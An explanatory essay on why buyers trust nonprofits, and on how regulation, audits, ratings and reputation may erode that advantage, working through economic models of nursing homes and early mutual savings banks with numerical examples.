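# How regulation, certification and reputation erode the trust advantage of nonprofits

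## Why buyers trust nonprofits, and what could replace that trust

A nonprofit may charge for its services and end the year with a surplus, but the people who control it may not pay that surplus to themselves. Nonprofits run most American hospitals, and they compete with shareholder-owned companies to provide nursing care, child care and health insurance. The leading economic explanation for their presence is that buyers who cannot judge quality prefer nonprofits because they trust a seller that has less to gain from cheating them. If this explanation is right, nonprofits should lose ground wherever something else starts to protect buyers, such as inspections, published ratings or state guarantees. The question now also applies to AI companies. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, count Anthropic among modern nonprofit enterprises because its founders gave a charitable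 trust control over it.

### A purchase that the buyer cannot check

A daughter looking for a nursing home for her father, who has dementia, can compare fees, walk the corridors and read the menu. But most of the care she is paying for happens when she is not there, such as helping him drink in the afternoon or answering his bell at three in the morning. He cannot reliably tell her about it, press a complaint or find himself another home. If she suspects neglect, she will struggle to prove it, because a court would find it hard to measure whether the home kept a promise of attentive care.

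The law professor Henry Hansmann, who set out the trust theory in 1980, used nursing care as one of his main examples. He argued that competition protects buyers when they can compare offers, agree on clear terms and find out afterwards whether the seller kept to them. He used the term "contract failure" for cases where buyers cannot judge or cannot enforce the quality that the seller promised. According to Hwang and Lund, he saw a further problem in nursing homes, where the bill often goes to an insurer that has less at stake in the quality of care than the resident does.

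Nonprofits address contract failure through a legal rule, the nondistribution constraint. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, defines it as a ban on distributing the organisation's earnings to anyone who controls it, such as members, directors or officers. The organisation may still make a profit. The rule affects the daughter's problem by changing the motives of whoever manages the home.

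The economist Maitreesh Ghatak gives a simple version of the argument in Powell and Bromley's handbook *The Nonprofit Sector* (2020). High-quality service costs more to produce than low-quality service, but customers cannot tell them apart, so both sell at the same price. In a hypothetical example, a care home charges each resident $9,000 a month. High-quality care costs the home $9,000 per resident, and low-quality care costs $7,000. The owner of a for-profit home who switches to low-quality care gains $2,000 a month per resident and loses no customers, because they cannot see the difference. The director of a nonprofit home could make the same cut, but she would have to keep the money in the organisation and could not take it as profit, so she has much less reason to do it.

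A nonprofit director still has some reason to skimp on care, because she can turn the saving into perquisites, meaning benefits other than cash profit, such as a better office or shorter hours. Ghatak follows the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer in treating each dollar taken this way as worth only a fraction of a dollar to her. If that fraction is 30 cents, the temptation in the example falls from $2,000 to $600. The drawback for everyone is that she also gains little by cutting waste.

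*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects this reasoning. Poor service saves effort as well as money, so a manager who cannot keep the money can still benefit by working less. The article argues that it doesn't matter whether the nonprofit manager gains less from cheating than a for-profit owner would, because each considers only whether there is a gain, and for both there is. That seems right if nothing weighs against cheating. But if the manager has a conscience or faces some small risk of exposure, the size of the gain matters again, since a person who would skimp for $2,000 might not do it for $600. The article's other main objection, that the nonprofit form on its own is a poor signal of honesty, is harder to answer. Dishonest operators can adopt the form too, and giving up profits costs an inefficient operator less than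 it costs an efficient one.

Car repair is also a puzzle for the theory. Few buyers are as helpless as a driver whose mechanic recommends expensive engine work, yet Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, knew of no nonprofit garages. He concluded that the ban on distributing profits reassures buyers only in fields that attract workers who care about the work itself and may accept lower pay to do it. Buyers know that such people go into nursing or scholarship. They don't have the same impression of nonprofit mechanics, and might expect them to be lazy. If Shaviro is right, people trust a nonprofit nursing home partly because of its staff rather than its legal form, and inspections that make cheating harder everywhere would not remove that part of the trust.

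### Donors and paying customers

The theory fits some nonprofits far better than others. Hansmann distinguishes donative nonprofits, which rely mainly on gifts and grants, from commercial nonprofits, which rely on customer fees.

A donor to Oxfam is in effect buying food or medicine for a stranger in another country, and she has almost no way to learn whether it arrived. A donor to medical research faces a second problem because she cannot tell whether her cheque paid for research that the charity would not otherwise have done. The nondistribution constraint gives both donors reasonable assurance that their money goes into the work, and Hansmann observes that organisations that depend on donations are almost always nonprofits.

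Someone who buys a service for personal use can see some of what they are getting. For that reason Hansmann, replying to Professor Permut in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1981), called contract failure "a much weaker phenomenon" in the services that commercial nonprofits typically sell. About five in six private nursing homes at the time were for-profit, so most families did not feel that they could trust only a nonprofit, and they compared homes on what they could observe. He thought the legal form was likely to matter when homes looked much alike on price and visible service, or when customers were too frail or too unsure to rely on their own judgement.

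Permut's telephone survey of people around New Haven, Connecticut, fits that modest reading. Asked whether a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly than a for-profit organisation, 42 per cent said yes, 12 per cent said no, and most of the rest gave no definite answer. Only 28 per cent said they would care whether a nursing home was labelled nonprofit, while 55 per cent said they would not. But the respondents were more or less random members of the public, and presumably few had ever had to choose a nursing home. A survey of 119 users of child care, which Hansmann also cites, came closer to sampling real buyers. All but 8 per cent could say what kind of organisation they had chosen, and 55 per cent of those with an opinion thought it was hard for parents to judge the quality of care.

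Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argues that contract failure affects only donors, and that organisations built around customers solve a different problem. By 1996 Hansmann had grown more doubtful about commercial nonprofits. He found no good evidence that those in human services offered significantly better quality than for-profit firms at similar prices, and he named early nineteenth-century savings banks as perhaps the only clear case of commercial nonprofits arising to solve a problem of trust.

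The daughter falls between the two types. She pays a fee, which makes the home a commercial nonprofit, but like a donor she is buying for someone who cannot report back to her. A trust advantage is the extra demand or higher price that a seller gets because buyers expect its legal form to keep it from cheating. Among paying customers, this advantage is most likely to exist in cases like hers, and a substitute would also have the most to replace there.

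### What could do the same job

Hansmann calls the nondistribution constraint "a rather blunt instrument for consumer protection" and notes that regulation and reputation can also reassure the customers of for-profit firms.

| Substitute | What the buyer learns, or what it protects the buyer from |
|---|---|
| Public supervision or insurance | Protects the buyer from loss if the seller fails or cheats; the buyer need not learn anything about the seller |
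| Licensing | Keeps sellers below a minimum standard out of the market; the buyer learns only that a seller has met the minimum |
| Ratings and report cards | The buyer learns how sellers compare on whatever the rater measures |
| Certification | The buyer learns that a body independent of both sides attests to a given standard |
| Reputation | The buyer learns how the seller treated earlier customers; a seller with a name to lose has a reason not to cheat |
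| Expert buyers | Someone able to judge quality, such as a doctor or a large employer, chooses or bargains for the buyer |

A state guarantee removes the buyer's reason to care who the seller is, whereas a rating helps the daughter only if a better home within reach has a free bed. Nearly everything in the table depends on verifiable quality, the part of quality that an outsider can establish well enough for it to be used in contracts, regulation or certification. An inspector can count the nurses on a night shift, but it is much harder to report whether they are patient with a frightened man, although a daughter who visits often may come to know. Reputation and expert buyers may reflect a little more of the quality that is hard to verify, since both can draw on the experience of people who used the service.

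Buyers can want devices such as ratings even where every seller is a nonprofit. Brody (1996), in *Agents Without Principals*, points out that the nondistribution constraint cannot help anyone choose between two competing nonprofits, because both are subject to it. So the arrival of ratings in a market does not by itself show that buyers there have stopped trusting nonprofits.

### The forecast

For commercial nonprofits, the prediction follows almost directly from Hansmann's argument. The nonprofit form has disadvantages, such as a weaker motive to economise and no access to shareholders' capital, which buyers have reason to accept when nothing else protects them. Once regulation or reputation protects buyers, a for-profit seller can offer the same assurance without those disadvantages. Where customers can police sellers reasonably well, Hansmann expects nonprofits to be less efficient because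 of their weaker incentives. He adds that the disadvantage is easy to exaggerate, since studies had not clearly shown commercial nonprofits in human services to be worse at controlling costs. If it is small, a nonprofit could lose its trust advantage and still survive for a long time. Later theorists have formalised the argument. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009), for example, finds that an entrepreneur will prefer for-profit status when sellers can sustain reputations.

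Ben-Ner (2002), in *The shifting boundaries of the mixed economy*, turned the idea into a forecast. He expected better technology for sending, storing, searching and analysing information to erode the advantage of nonprofits, along with growth in the effective size of markets. (Larger markets presumably matter because they give more people a reason to collect and sell information about sellers.)

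Ben-Ner also thought better information could help nonprofits. The information that helps a customer judge a for-profit home also helps donors and other stakeholders watch a nonprofit one. With easier access to budgets and operating records, they could audit managers more strictly and control them more closely, which would make nonprofits more efficient. There was probably room for improvement. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found significant signs that elite workers had captured the organisation in all four types he studied: hospitals, museums, universities and the church. Market competition was the main check on these workers. Ben-Ner thought the net effect of better information was hard to predict, but he expected the economic weight of nonprofits, and their distinctive features, to wane.

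### What would count as evidence

Market share is the most obvious test. If a substitute such as certification replaces trust in nonprofits, their share of customers should fall after the substitute matures, and fall most where buyers had been least able to judge quality themselves.

A second test is the quality gap between nonprofit and for-profit sellers, which should shrink as for-profit sellers lose the chance to skimp unnoticed. A smaller gap supports this prediction if for-profit nursing homes have hired more nurses, but not if nonprofit homes have let their standards slip, since that would not show that anything has replaced the protection that nonprofit status gave buyers. Researchers can also measure only some aspects of quality, so the gap may close on the items in a report card and remain elsewhere. The test also requires that there was a gap to begin with, which Hansmann's reading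 of the evidence puts in doubt for several industries.

Price offers a third test. Families who pay more for a nonprofit home than for a for-profit home that looks the same to them are paying for reassurance, and they should no longer pay extra once they can get that reassurance elsewhere. But nonprofit nursing homes tend to serve the expensive, high-quality end of the market, as Hansmann notes, so some of any price difference reflects costlier care.

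Nonprofits' market share is the easiest of these to measure, but also the easiest to misread, because it can fall even if buyers trust nonprofits as much as before. When demand rises quickly, nonprofits expand slowly, partly because they cannot sell stock to raise money, and for-profit firms fill the gap.

When demand stalls, the distortion is reversed. Hansmann imagines a town with two hospitals, each with $100 million in assets and each paying half its earnings in tax. The for-profit hospital earns $15 million, or $7.5 million after tax. This equals the market return, so its owners neither add nor withdraw capital. The nonprofit is less efficient and earns $6 million, or $3 million after tax. A for-profit company with that return would come under pressure to sell up, but the nonprofit has no owners who expect a return, so it can spend the $3 million on new buildings and grow by 3 per cent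 a year. If it did this for twenty years and found patients for the extra beds, it would have about $181 million in assets while its rival still had $100 million, giving it 64 per cent of the town's hospital capital. It would have gained that share without being better or more trusted than its rival, and without any subsidy.

Nonprofits often receive subsidies, such as tax exemption, and regulators have sometimes favoured them. Some began as charities and kept the nonprofit legal form after donations stopped.

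Hwang and Lund argue that rankings, review sites and accreditation have already undercut contract failure in colleges, hospitals and nursing homes, yet only about 700 of nearly 4,000 American post-secondary institutions are for-profit. They infer that something besides trust keeps nonprofits going, and propose that a sense of purpose partly fills the role that shareholders play elsewhere. That may be so, but trapped capital and subsidies would also keep the nonprofit share high after the trust advantage had gone. Hwang and Lund also point to the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture maker IKEA, for-profit companies that are controlled by foundations and sell products anyone can judge. Probably no one buys a beer because of who receives the brewer's dividends. The success of these companies is a good reason to think that firms can do without controlling shareholders, but it has little bearing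 on whether the daughter would still look for a nonprofit home once she could read a reliable inspection report.

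## A model of when verification makes for-profit status the better choice

The daughter can only choose a nonprofit home if somebody has opened one. A founder who picks the nonprofit form gives up her claim to the profits, so buyers' trust has to bring her something in return. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled when it does in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. In their model, trust lets her charge a higher price. How much higher depends on how much of the service buyers must take on trust, so we can also use the model to see how a founder's choice changes when an inspector or auditor takes over some of the checking.

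### What the founder gives up and what she gains

Vlassopoulos later restated the model in a compact notation. The founder first chooses a legal form. She then sells her service to a buyer who pays in advance, and only after that does she decide how good to make it. The buyer pays

P = z − m(q̂ − q)

In this formula, q is the unverifiable quality that the buyer expects, and q̂ is a benchmark for good service. A service that reaches the benchmark sells for z, and buyers pay m less for each unit by which they expect quality to fall short. In nursing care, q might include how readily staff sedate residents to keep them quiet. Glaeser and Shleifer describe this as a cheap way to cut costs, and for-profit homes evidently did it more than nonprofit ones. A daughter may notice that her father is always drowsy but be unable to prove neglect.

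Producing quality q costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. The founder also loses utility b for every unit by which quality falls below the benchmark, either because she has a conscience or because she minds what people think of her. A for-profit founder keeps the whole surplus, P − c(q), while a nonprofit founder can take it only as perquisites, each dollar of which is worth a fraction δ of a dollar to her.

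When she decides on quality she already has the buyer's money, so the price no longer affects her decision. For a for-profit founder, a small improvement costs c′(q) in cash, the marginal cost, and eases her conscience by b. She goes on improving the service until the two are equal:

c′(q) = b

A nonprofit founder pays for the same improvement out of perquisites, which she values at only δ on the dollar. She stops where δc′(q) = b, which is the same as

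c′(q) = b/δ

Because b/δ is larger than b, and marginal cost rises with quality, she provides better service than the for-profit founder would.

The result depends on b being above zero, because the nonprofit form only amplifies scruples the founder already has. A founder with no conscience and no concern for her reputation has b = 0. Both conditions then reduce to c′(q) = 0, and she provides as little as she can under either form. This is the case behind the argument in *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* that nonprofit managers have as much reason to cheat as for-profit owners.

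Buyers can work all this out, so they pay a nonprofit more. The premium is m times the difference in quality. Against it the founder must set the part of the surplus that she loses by taking it as perquisites. There is one value of m, written m*, at which the two forms leave her equally well off. Above it she chooses nonprofit status, and below it she chooses for-profit status. (The published proposition has the two forms the wrong way round, but the discussion beneath it and the proof in the appendix have them right.)

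The model depends on two conditions. First, the founder must be unable to charge nonprofit prices and then convert the firm to for-profit status to pocket the money. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made this commitment fairly credible, despite some abuses when hospitals converted. Second, as Vlassopoulos points out, buyers must know which kind of firm they are dealing with. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Choi (2015), in *Non-Profit Status and Relational Sanctions*, cites work by Malani and David, who found that nonprofits do not seem to advertise their status much in telephone directories or online, even though firms that adopted the form in order to charge more would have reason to do so.

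### A worked example

Suppose c(q) = q²/2, so that marginal cost is q, and b = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and z = q̂ = 1. The for-profit founder then provides quality of 0.2 and the nonprofit founder provides 0.4. The founder's payoff is 0.82 − 0.8m if she runs a for-profit and 0.34 − 0.3m if she runs a nonprofit.

When m is low, the for-profit form pays much better. But a rise in m hurts the for-profit founder more. Her service falls further below the benchmark, so buyers mark it down more, and she bears the whole markdown, whereas the nonprofit founder feels only half of hers. The two payoffs are equal at m* = 0.96. With this cost function, the general formula is m* = (z − b²/2δ)/q̂, so the cut-off is lower for a more scrupulous founder and higher in a more lucrative market.

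When buyers care a great deal about what they cannot verify (m = 1.05), the founder gets 0.025 as a nonprofit and −0.02 as a for-profit, so she would rather not open a for-profit at all. Buyers trust the nonprofit enough to give it about twice the surplus, 0.29 against 0.14. Half of the nonprofit's surplus is worth slightly more to her than all of the for-profit's, and her conscience troubles her less as a nonprofit.

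Glaeser and Shleifer mention that their model extends easily to a verifiable component of quality. If an audit makes a fifth of quality verifiable, the simplest assumption is that both kinds of firm then supply that fifth in full, at no extra cost. Buyers then have only four-fifths as much to worry about, so m falls from 1.05 to 0.84.

| | Nonprofit, no audit | For-profit, no audit | Nonprofit, audited | For-profit, audited |
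|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable quality | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Price | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.496 | 0.328 |
| Cost of production | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Surplus | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.416 | 0.308 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 0.145 | 0.14 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| Non-cash cost of falling short | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Founder's payoff | 0.025 | −0.02 | 0.088 | 0.148 |

The audit raises the price of both services and more than triples a nonprofit founder's payoff. But it raises the for-profit payoff by more, from −0.02 to 0.148, so the founder now prefers that form. Verification can therefore lead founders to choose for-profit status even when it also makes the nonprofit form more rewarding.

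### Less trust to replace, and sometimes less quality

A founder who switches to for-profit status because of the audit provides 0.2 of the quality that the auditor cannot see, down from 0.4. Before the audit, buyers valued the nonprofit's shortfall at 0.63 (1.05 × 0.6). Afterwards, they value the for-profit's at 0.672 (0.84 × 0.8). The service is slightly worse overall, even though the part that the auditor checks is now perfect. In this example, buyers who move from a nonprofit to a for-profit get worse service whenever the audit covers less than a quarter of quality.

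The father with dementia gets worse care, but his daughter, the paying customer, is no worse off because the price has fallen by the same 0.042.

An expensive audit can reverse the founder's choice. The fee comes out of the surplus, so it costs a for-profit founder its full amount and a nonprofit founder only half. With a fee of 0.12 per firm, both forms give the founder 0.028, and with a higher fee the nonprofit form is better again. Glaeser and Shleifer show more generally that high profits favour the for-profit form, because perquisites are a poor way to enjoy a lot of money. A fee of 0.12 would take more than a third of the for-profit's price, and an audit alone would rarely cost that much. But the model favours the for-profit form by assuming that firms supply the verified part at no cost. If a firm has to hire more nurses to pass the audit, their wages also count towards the 0.12.

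In the same example, a little verification may be enough to shift a whole industry. Suppose m is spread evenly across buyers from 0.5 to 1.1. Without an audit, nonprofits serve the buyers with m above 0.96, about 23 per cent of the total. If an audit verifies a tenth of quality, every buyer's m falls by a tenth, so the range becomes 0.45 to 0.99 and only about 6 per cent of buyers remain above the cut-off. Verifying 13 per cent of quality would leave no buyers above it.

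The fall is this steep partly because the model assumes that all founders are alike. If some had stronger scruples than others, their cut-offs would differ and they would leave the nonprofit form at different points. The steepness also depends on how many buyers start just above the cut-off. The spread also leaves out buyers whom nobody serves. At m = 1.2, neither form is worth opening, since the founder would get −0.02 as a nonprofit and −0.14 as a for-profit. Verifying a tenth of quality lowers m to 1.08, where she would earn 0.016 as a nonprofit but still lose 0.044 as a for-profit. A modest audit could therefore create nonprofits in a market where distrust has kept everyone out, so the prediction that their share will fall applies only to markets that already exist.

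### When customers come back

The model so far ignores how one sale affects future sales. Owners of care homes hope to stay in business for decades, and families talk to one another, so a home that neglects its residents may lose future customers. The fear of losing them may be enough to keep a for-profit home honest.

Vlassopoulos adds this possibility by repeating the game without end. The buyer still pays in advance, but she sees afterwards what quality she got, though she cannot prove it. Buyers keep paying for high quality until the founder cheats once, and from then on they pay only the price they would offer in a single sale. The buyer need not be the same person each time. A child-care centre has any one family for only a few years, but each new family can learn how it treated the last. He also mentions published report cards as a way to spread this information.

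A founder who can make this promise credibly will offer much better service, because buyers will pay a higher price for it. In his model, the for-profit founder then chooses quality so that c′(q) = b + m. In the worked example, with m = 1.05, she chooses quality of 1.25, compared with 0.2 in a single sale. (Quality can exceed the benchmark of 1, and buyers then pay more than z.) Her payoff is 0.531 each period. A nonprofit founder with a good reputation would offer even better service, 1.45, but would get only 0.301. The nonprofit form's only benefit to her was that it reassured buyers, so she has no reason to choose it once reputation can reassure them.

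The promise is credible if she is patient enough. Vlassopoulos measures patience with a discount factor β, the value today of a dollar in the next period. In the example, a for-profit founder who cheats gets 1.083 once, by charging for quality of 1.25 and delivering 0.2. After that she gets 0.025 a period, because the model lets a disgraced for-profit founder start again as a nonprofit. She does better by being honest if β is above about 0.52. A nonprofit founder gains less from cheating but also has less to lose, and her threshold is 0.50.

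This leaves three cases. Patient founders choose for-profit status and provide high quality. When β is below 0.50, neither form can sustain a reputation, and the analysis of a single sale applies. In between, where buyers care enough about unverifiable quality, only a nonprofit can sustain a reputation.

The middle range is very narrow. It runs from 0.50 to 0.52 in the worked example, and with the numbers in Vlassopoulos's own illustration it never extends much past 0.51. A period in the model is the time buyers take to find out about quality. If that is a month or a year, most founders would seem to be patient enough to fall above the range. But a founder who values a dollar next year at 90 cents today values a dollar in six years at 53 cents, and one in seven years at 48 cents, so if families needed seven years to learn how a home had treated its residents, no reputation could survive.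 On this reading, an inspection report or a review site works by shortening the delay, and it can favour for-profits without making any part of quality verifiable enough to write into a contract.

Vlassopoulos concludes that contract failure explains less than economists had supposed where customers pay for the service and buy it repeatedly. He uses this result to explain child care in the United States and Canada, where nonprofit centres score somewhat better on average but some for-profit centres are excellent. For-profits serve all the parents who care little about unverifiable quality, which lowers their average, while patient for-profit founders compete at the top of the quality range.

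He also describes a situation in which the older result returns. If free entry lowers profits until firms find honesty only just worthwhile, the form that needs less patience should drive out the other. Above m*, that form is the nonprofit. The case for the for-profit form therefore depends on its founder keeping enough profit to be worth protecting.

### Customers who punish bad luck

Customers see quality perfectly in Vlassopoulos's model, but in Choi's they see only results, which depend partly on luck. A resident may fall and break a hip in a well-run home, and a careless home may have good results for a year. Choi's founder has no conscience and decides each period whether to take care or skimp.

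After a bad result, customers stay away just long enough to make skimping unprofitable, then come back. Founders therefore take care under either legal form. Expected quality is then the same under both, and the price is roughly the same. But even careful homes sometimes have bad results and lose customers, so a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form because customers punish it less.

In the basic version of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, every dollar of perquisites is worth the same δ to a nonprofit's director. Choi instead assumes that each further dollar is worth less than the one before, because a director can use only so many corner offices and holidays, and large benefits attract the attention of the tax authorities. Money saved by skimping would add to the perquisites she already has, so she has little reason to skimp, and customers need only a short boycott to deter her.

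An illustration with invented numbers shows when this matters. A careful home makes a surplus of $10,000 a month, and skimping would add $20,000. A nonprofit founder values the first $10,000 of perquisites at 80 cents on the dollar and everything beyond that at 20 cents. Skimping is therefore worth $20,000 a month to a for-profit founder and $4,000 to a nonprofit one. Let ε be the chance that careful work turns out badly, and also the chance that skimped work turns out well. Skimping raises the risk of a boycott from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. To deter it, a boycott must cost the founder her gain from skimping divided by 1 − 2ε, and a careful founder bears that cost with probability ε each month. Her long-run return per month is

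for-profit: 10,000 − 20,000 × ε/(1 − 2ε)

nonprofit: 8,000 − 4,000 × ε/(1 − 2ε)

If results reveal effort perfectly (ε = 0), customers never need to boycott a careful home and the for-profit founder is $2,000 better off. At ε = 0.1, both forms return $7,500. At ε = 0.2, the for-profit returns about $3,300 and the nonprofit about $6,700. Choi notes that if perquisites lost value at a constant rate, boycotts would have to last equally long for both forms and the nonprofit founder would always do worse.

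So a selfish founder chooses the nonprofit form when results are a poor guide to effort, and when the law or common sense makes large perquisites much harder to enjoy than small ones. Thin profit margins also favor the nonprofit form, because they reduce what she gives up by choosing it but not the temptation to skimp, which depends on the cost saving rather than the price. Taxes on for-profit earnings can also lead her to choose it.

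In this model, verification gives customers a better signal. Customers who have an inspection report as well as their own experience can reserve boycotts for homes where both are bad, so they boycott fewer careful homes that had bad luck. This helps both nonprofits and for-profits, but it helps for-profits more because their boycotts last longer. Choi expects better disclosure to lead more founders to choose for-profit status.

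For this account to work, customers have to know roughly how tempted each kind of founder is and agree on how long to stay away. Choi concedes that this is a heavy burden and suggests that market participants may learn by experience. It is hardest to imagine customers staying away in the daughter's case, because moving a frail man to another home may harm him more than leaving him where he is. The people who know most about a home are the least able to leave it, though new families can still avoid one with a bad reputation.

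Choi suggests that his result may explain why researchers have had trouble finding clear differences in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation is that both forms may well provide the same verifiable quality, and that nonprofits may be better only in ways that researchers, like courts, find hard to measure. A finding of no difference is consistent with both explanations.

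*The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar, 2026) gives a different reason why quality can be equal under either legal form, for organisations funded partly by donations. It covers firms such as microfinance lenders, which deal directly with the poor people they mean to help. A lender that sees who repays learns what each borrower needs. When the people it helps vary a great deal in ability, a founder who cares about doing this well will do so whether the firm is nonprofit or for-profit. Eldar adds that a certifier can check that such a firm really does business with the people it claims to help, without measuring the good it does, which is often impossible. He excludes nursing homes and hospitals from the argument. The check would not help the daughter, since every home deals directly with its residents and would pass.

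### Buyers who know and buyers who don't

The models so far assume that all buyers in a market have the same information. Hirth (1999), in *Consumer information and competition between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes*, studies a market in which only some buyers can judge quality. The sellers are altruistic nonprofits, open for-profits, and what he calls for-profits in disguise, which register as nonprofits to exploit the trust that the altruistic ones have earned. These disguised firms make the nonprofit label less reliable, but Hirth shows that the label can still be a credible signal of quality under certain conditions.

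He also finds that nonprofits can improve care in for-profit homes. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, explain that in his model nonprofits drive out for-profits that charge high-quality prices for low-quality service, so uninformed buyers who still choose a for-profit get better care. If the nonprofit share is high enough, the difference in quality between the two forms can disappear.

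An invented example shows how this could happen. A for-profit home charges $10,000 a month per resident. Good care costs it $9,000 per resident and poor care costs $7,000. It has room for all 100 families in a town, half of whom can recognise poor care and would avoid it. Good care would attract every family and earn the home $100,000 a month. Poor care would attract only the 50 uninformed families, but at a margin of $3,000 each it would earn $150,000, so the home provides poor care. Then a nonprofit opens, and 30 of the uninformed families go there because they trust the nonprofit label. The for-profit can now earn $70,000 by providing good care to the remaining 70 families, or $60,000 by providing poor care to the 20 who are uninformed, so it switches to good care without having been inspected.

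Ratings could have the same effect. If a rating helped those 30 families recognise poor care, the home would earn $100,000 by providing good care but only $60,000 by providing poor care, so the town would not need the nonprofit to ensure good care.

Nursing homes provide some evidence for the spillover. Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes*, found that a larger nonprofit share raised quality in for-profit homes. The evidence from hospitals fits less well. Horwitz and Nichols reasoned that for-profits disguised as nonprofits should earn more where they face fewer altruistic rivals, which would raise average nonprofit margins in markets with many for-profits. They found no such effect, though they could not rule out that a few nonprofits were disguised for-profits.

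Once buyers can see quality for themselves, nonprofit status does little to disguise low quality. If nonprofits give up that status after a rating arrives, the worst should therefore do so first, as Jones, Propper and Smith (2017) found among American nursing homes in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*. Glaeser and Shleifer's model can produce the same order even if no nonprofit uses its status as a disguise. If founders differ in their scruples, the least scrupulous run the lowest-quality nonprofits, and in the worked example they would also be the first to switch to for-profit status.

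### Predictions shared and disputed

The models largely agree that better verification should increase for-profits' share of an existing market. Because these are models of founders, the effect should appear first in the legal form of new firms. The total share should change only slowly, since old nonprofits may survive on capital that no one can withdraw.

The models differ on what kind of verification is needed. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, as extended here, an outsider has to establish quality well enough for a contract to rely on it. In the models of repeated sales, buyers only need to learn about quality sooner or more accurately, even if they could never prove it. In Hirth's model, the information must reach people who did not already have it, so a detailed public report that only well-informed families read would change little.

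A verification scheme could partly undo its own effect on nonprofits if it lowers profit margins, either because it costs a lot to comply with or because it lets buyers bargain prices down. Thin margins favour the nonprofit form in Glaeser and Shleifer's model and in Choi's, and Vlassopoulos finds that for-profits can sustain a reputation more easily in a more profitable market. But Glaeser and Shleifer also argue that lower revenues can make nonprofit status less attractive. Doctors may prefer nonprofit hospitals because the surplus comes back to them as research budgets and good working conditions. When managed-care insurers reduced hospital revenues, there was less surplus to share, and a significant number of nonprofit hospitals converted to for-profit status.

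The models disagree most about the quality gap between nonprofits and for-profits. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits to be better at whatever can't be verified, both before and after an audit. Choi expects no gap in either case. In Hirth's model, the presence of nonprofits may be what closes the gap, and it could open if they left. A study that finds equal quality in a market with many nonprofits is therefore weak evidence that the market could do without them.

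This matters most when verification is partial. In the worked example, an audit that covered less than a quarter of quality left some residents with slightly worse care. Something similar can happen in the town with 100 families. Suppose a mediocre rating informs only 15 of the 50 uninformed families, and the nonprofit then closes because too few people still choose it for its label. The for-profit home can earn $100,000 by providing good care or $105,000 by providing poor care to the 35 families who still cannot tell the difference, so it goes back to poor care.

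## Bank supervision, deposit insurance and the decline of mutuals

The predicted effects can take decades to appear, and banking is one of the few industries with records long enough to test for them. A mutual is a bank or insurer without shareholders, nominally owned by its depositors or policyholders. In the United States, mutual and shareholder-owned banks operated side by side for more than a century before the federal government began to insure deposits in the 1930s.

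### A safe place for small savings

In 1830, a labourer in New York with $20 in savings had few places to keep it. Commercial banks mainly financed businesses and did not offer accounts for small, regular deposits, according to *Mutual Institutions*, a study by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Mutual savings banks did offer such accounts, and some named themselves after coins such as the dime to show how little they would accept.

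Shareholder-owned banks left labourers' savings to others because, Rasmusen (1988) argues in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, savers had good reason to fear for their money there. A bank takes a deposit, promises to return it with interest, and decides in the meantime whom to lend it to. For someone with $20 at stake, studying the bank's loans isn't worth the effort, but without insurance he could lose his savings if the loans went bad. Rasmusen reports that two in five American commercial banks founded before 1860 had failed by that year.

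Depositors did not control the mutuals either. In a mutual savings bank they had no vote, and the trustees or a similar board chose their own successors. Members of savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which began as clubs that pooled savings to finance homes, could vote but almost never did. The president of one in San Diego admitted that nobody had come to an annual meeting in thirty years. When a member of another association asked for a list of its members in 1958, the managers refused and returned his deposit. He sued and lost. So if mutuals protected savers, they did it by limiting what managers could take out, much as a nonprofit does.

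This helps to explain why Hansmann singled out early consumer savings banks as perhaps the only clear case of commercial nonprofits arising from contract failure. Neither past reliance on donations nor tax exemption explains these banks well. Philanthropists founded many of them and served as unpaid trustees, but the money came from depositors from the start, and there was no federal corporate income tax until 1913.

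Wadhwani (2011), in *Organizational Form and Industry Emergence*, finds some support for the trust explanation, but also finds that the mutual form benefited the entrepreneurs who used it and that some states gave mutuals regulatory and political advantages over shareholder-owned banks. By 1868, for example, at least one state let only mutuals call themselves savings banks. Such a law makes the label more informative but also keeps competitors out.

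### Twenty dollars in a stock bank or a mutual

Rasmusen uses a numerical example to show how a saver's choice depends on what the saver knows. The saver deposits $20 for one period, and the bank can invest in one of three projects. The safe project returns $1.20 for every dollar. The risky project returns $0.80 or $1.70 with equal odds. The bad project returns $0.10 or $1.80 with equal odds, so it loses money on average. The manager earns a wage of 5 cents for each dollar invested. In a mutual, he also takes perquisites worth 50 cents, the most he can take without legal risk.

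Suppose first that the saver can see how the bank will invest. A stock bank, which is owned by shareholders, does best by choosing the risky project and adding $12 of its shareholders' money to the saver's $20. If the project fails, the bank has $25.60, which covers $1.60 for the manager and $24 for the saver. If it succeeds, the bank has $54.40, and the shareholders keep $28.80 after the same two payments. The saver gets $24 either way because the shareholders carry the risk. On average, the shareholders receive $14.40 for their $12, the same 20 per cent return that the safe project offers.

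A mutual has no shareholders to back it. Its manager chooses the safe project, subtracts his wage and perquisites, and offers the saver $22.50, which is less than the stock bank's $24. (Rasmusen gives $21.50 because he subtracts the wage twice.) If all savers were this well informed, they would use stock banks and the mutuals would disappear.

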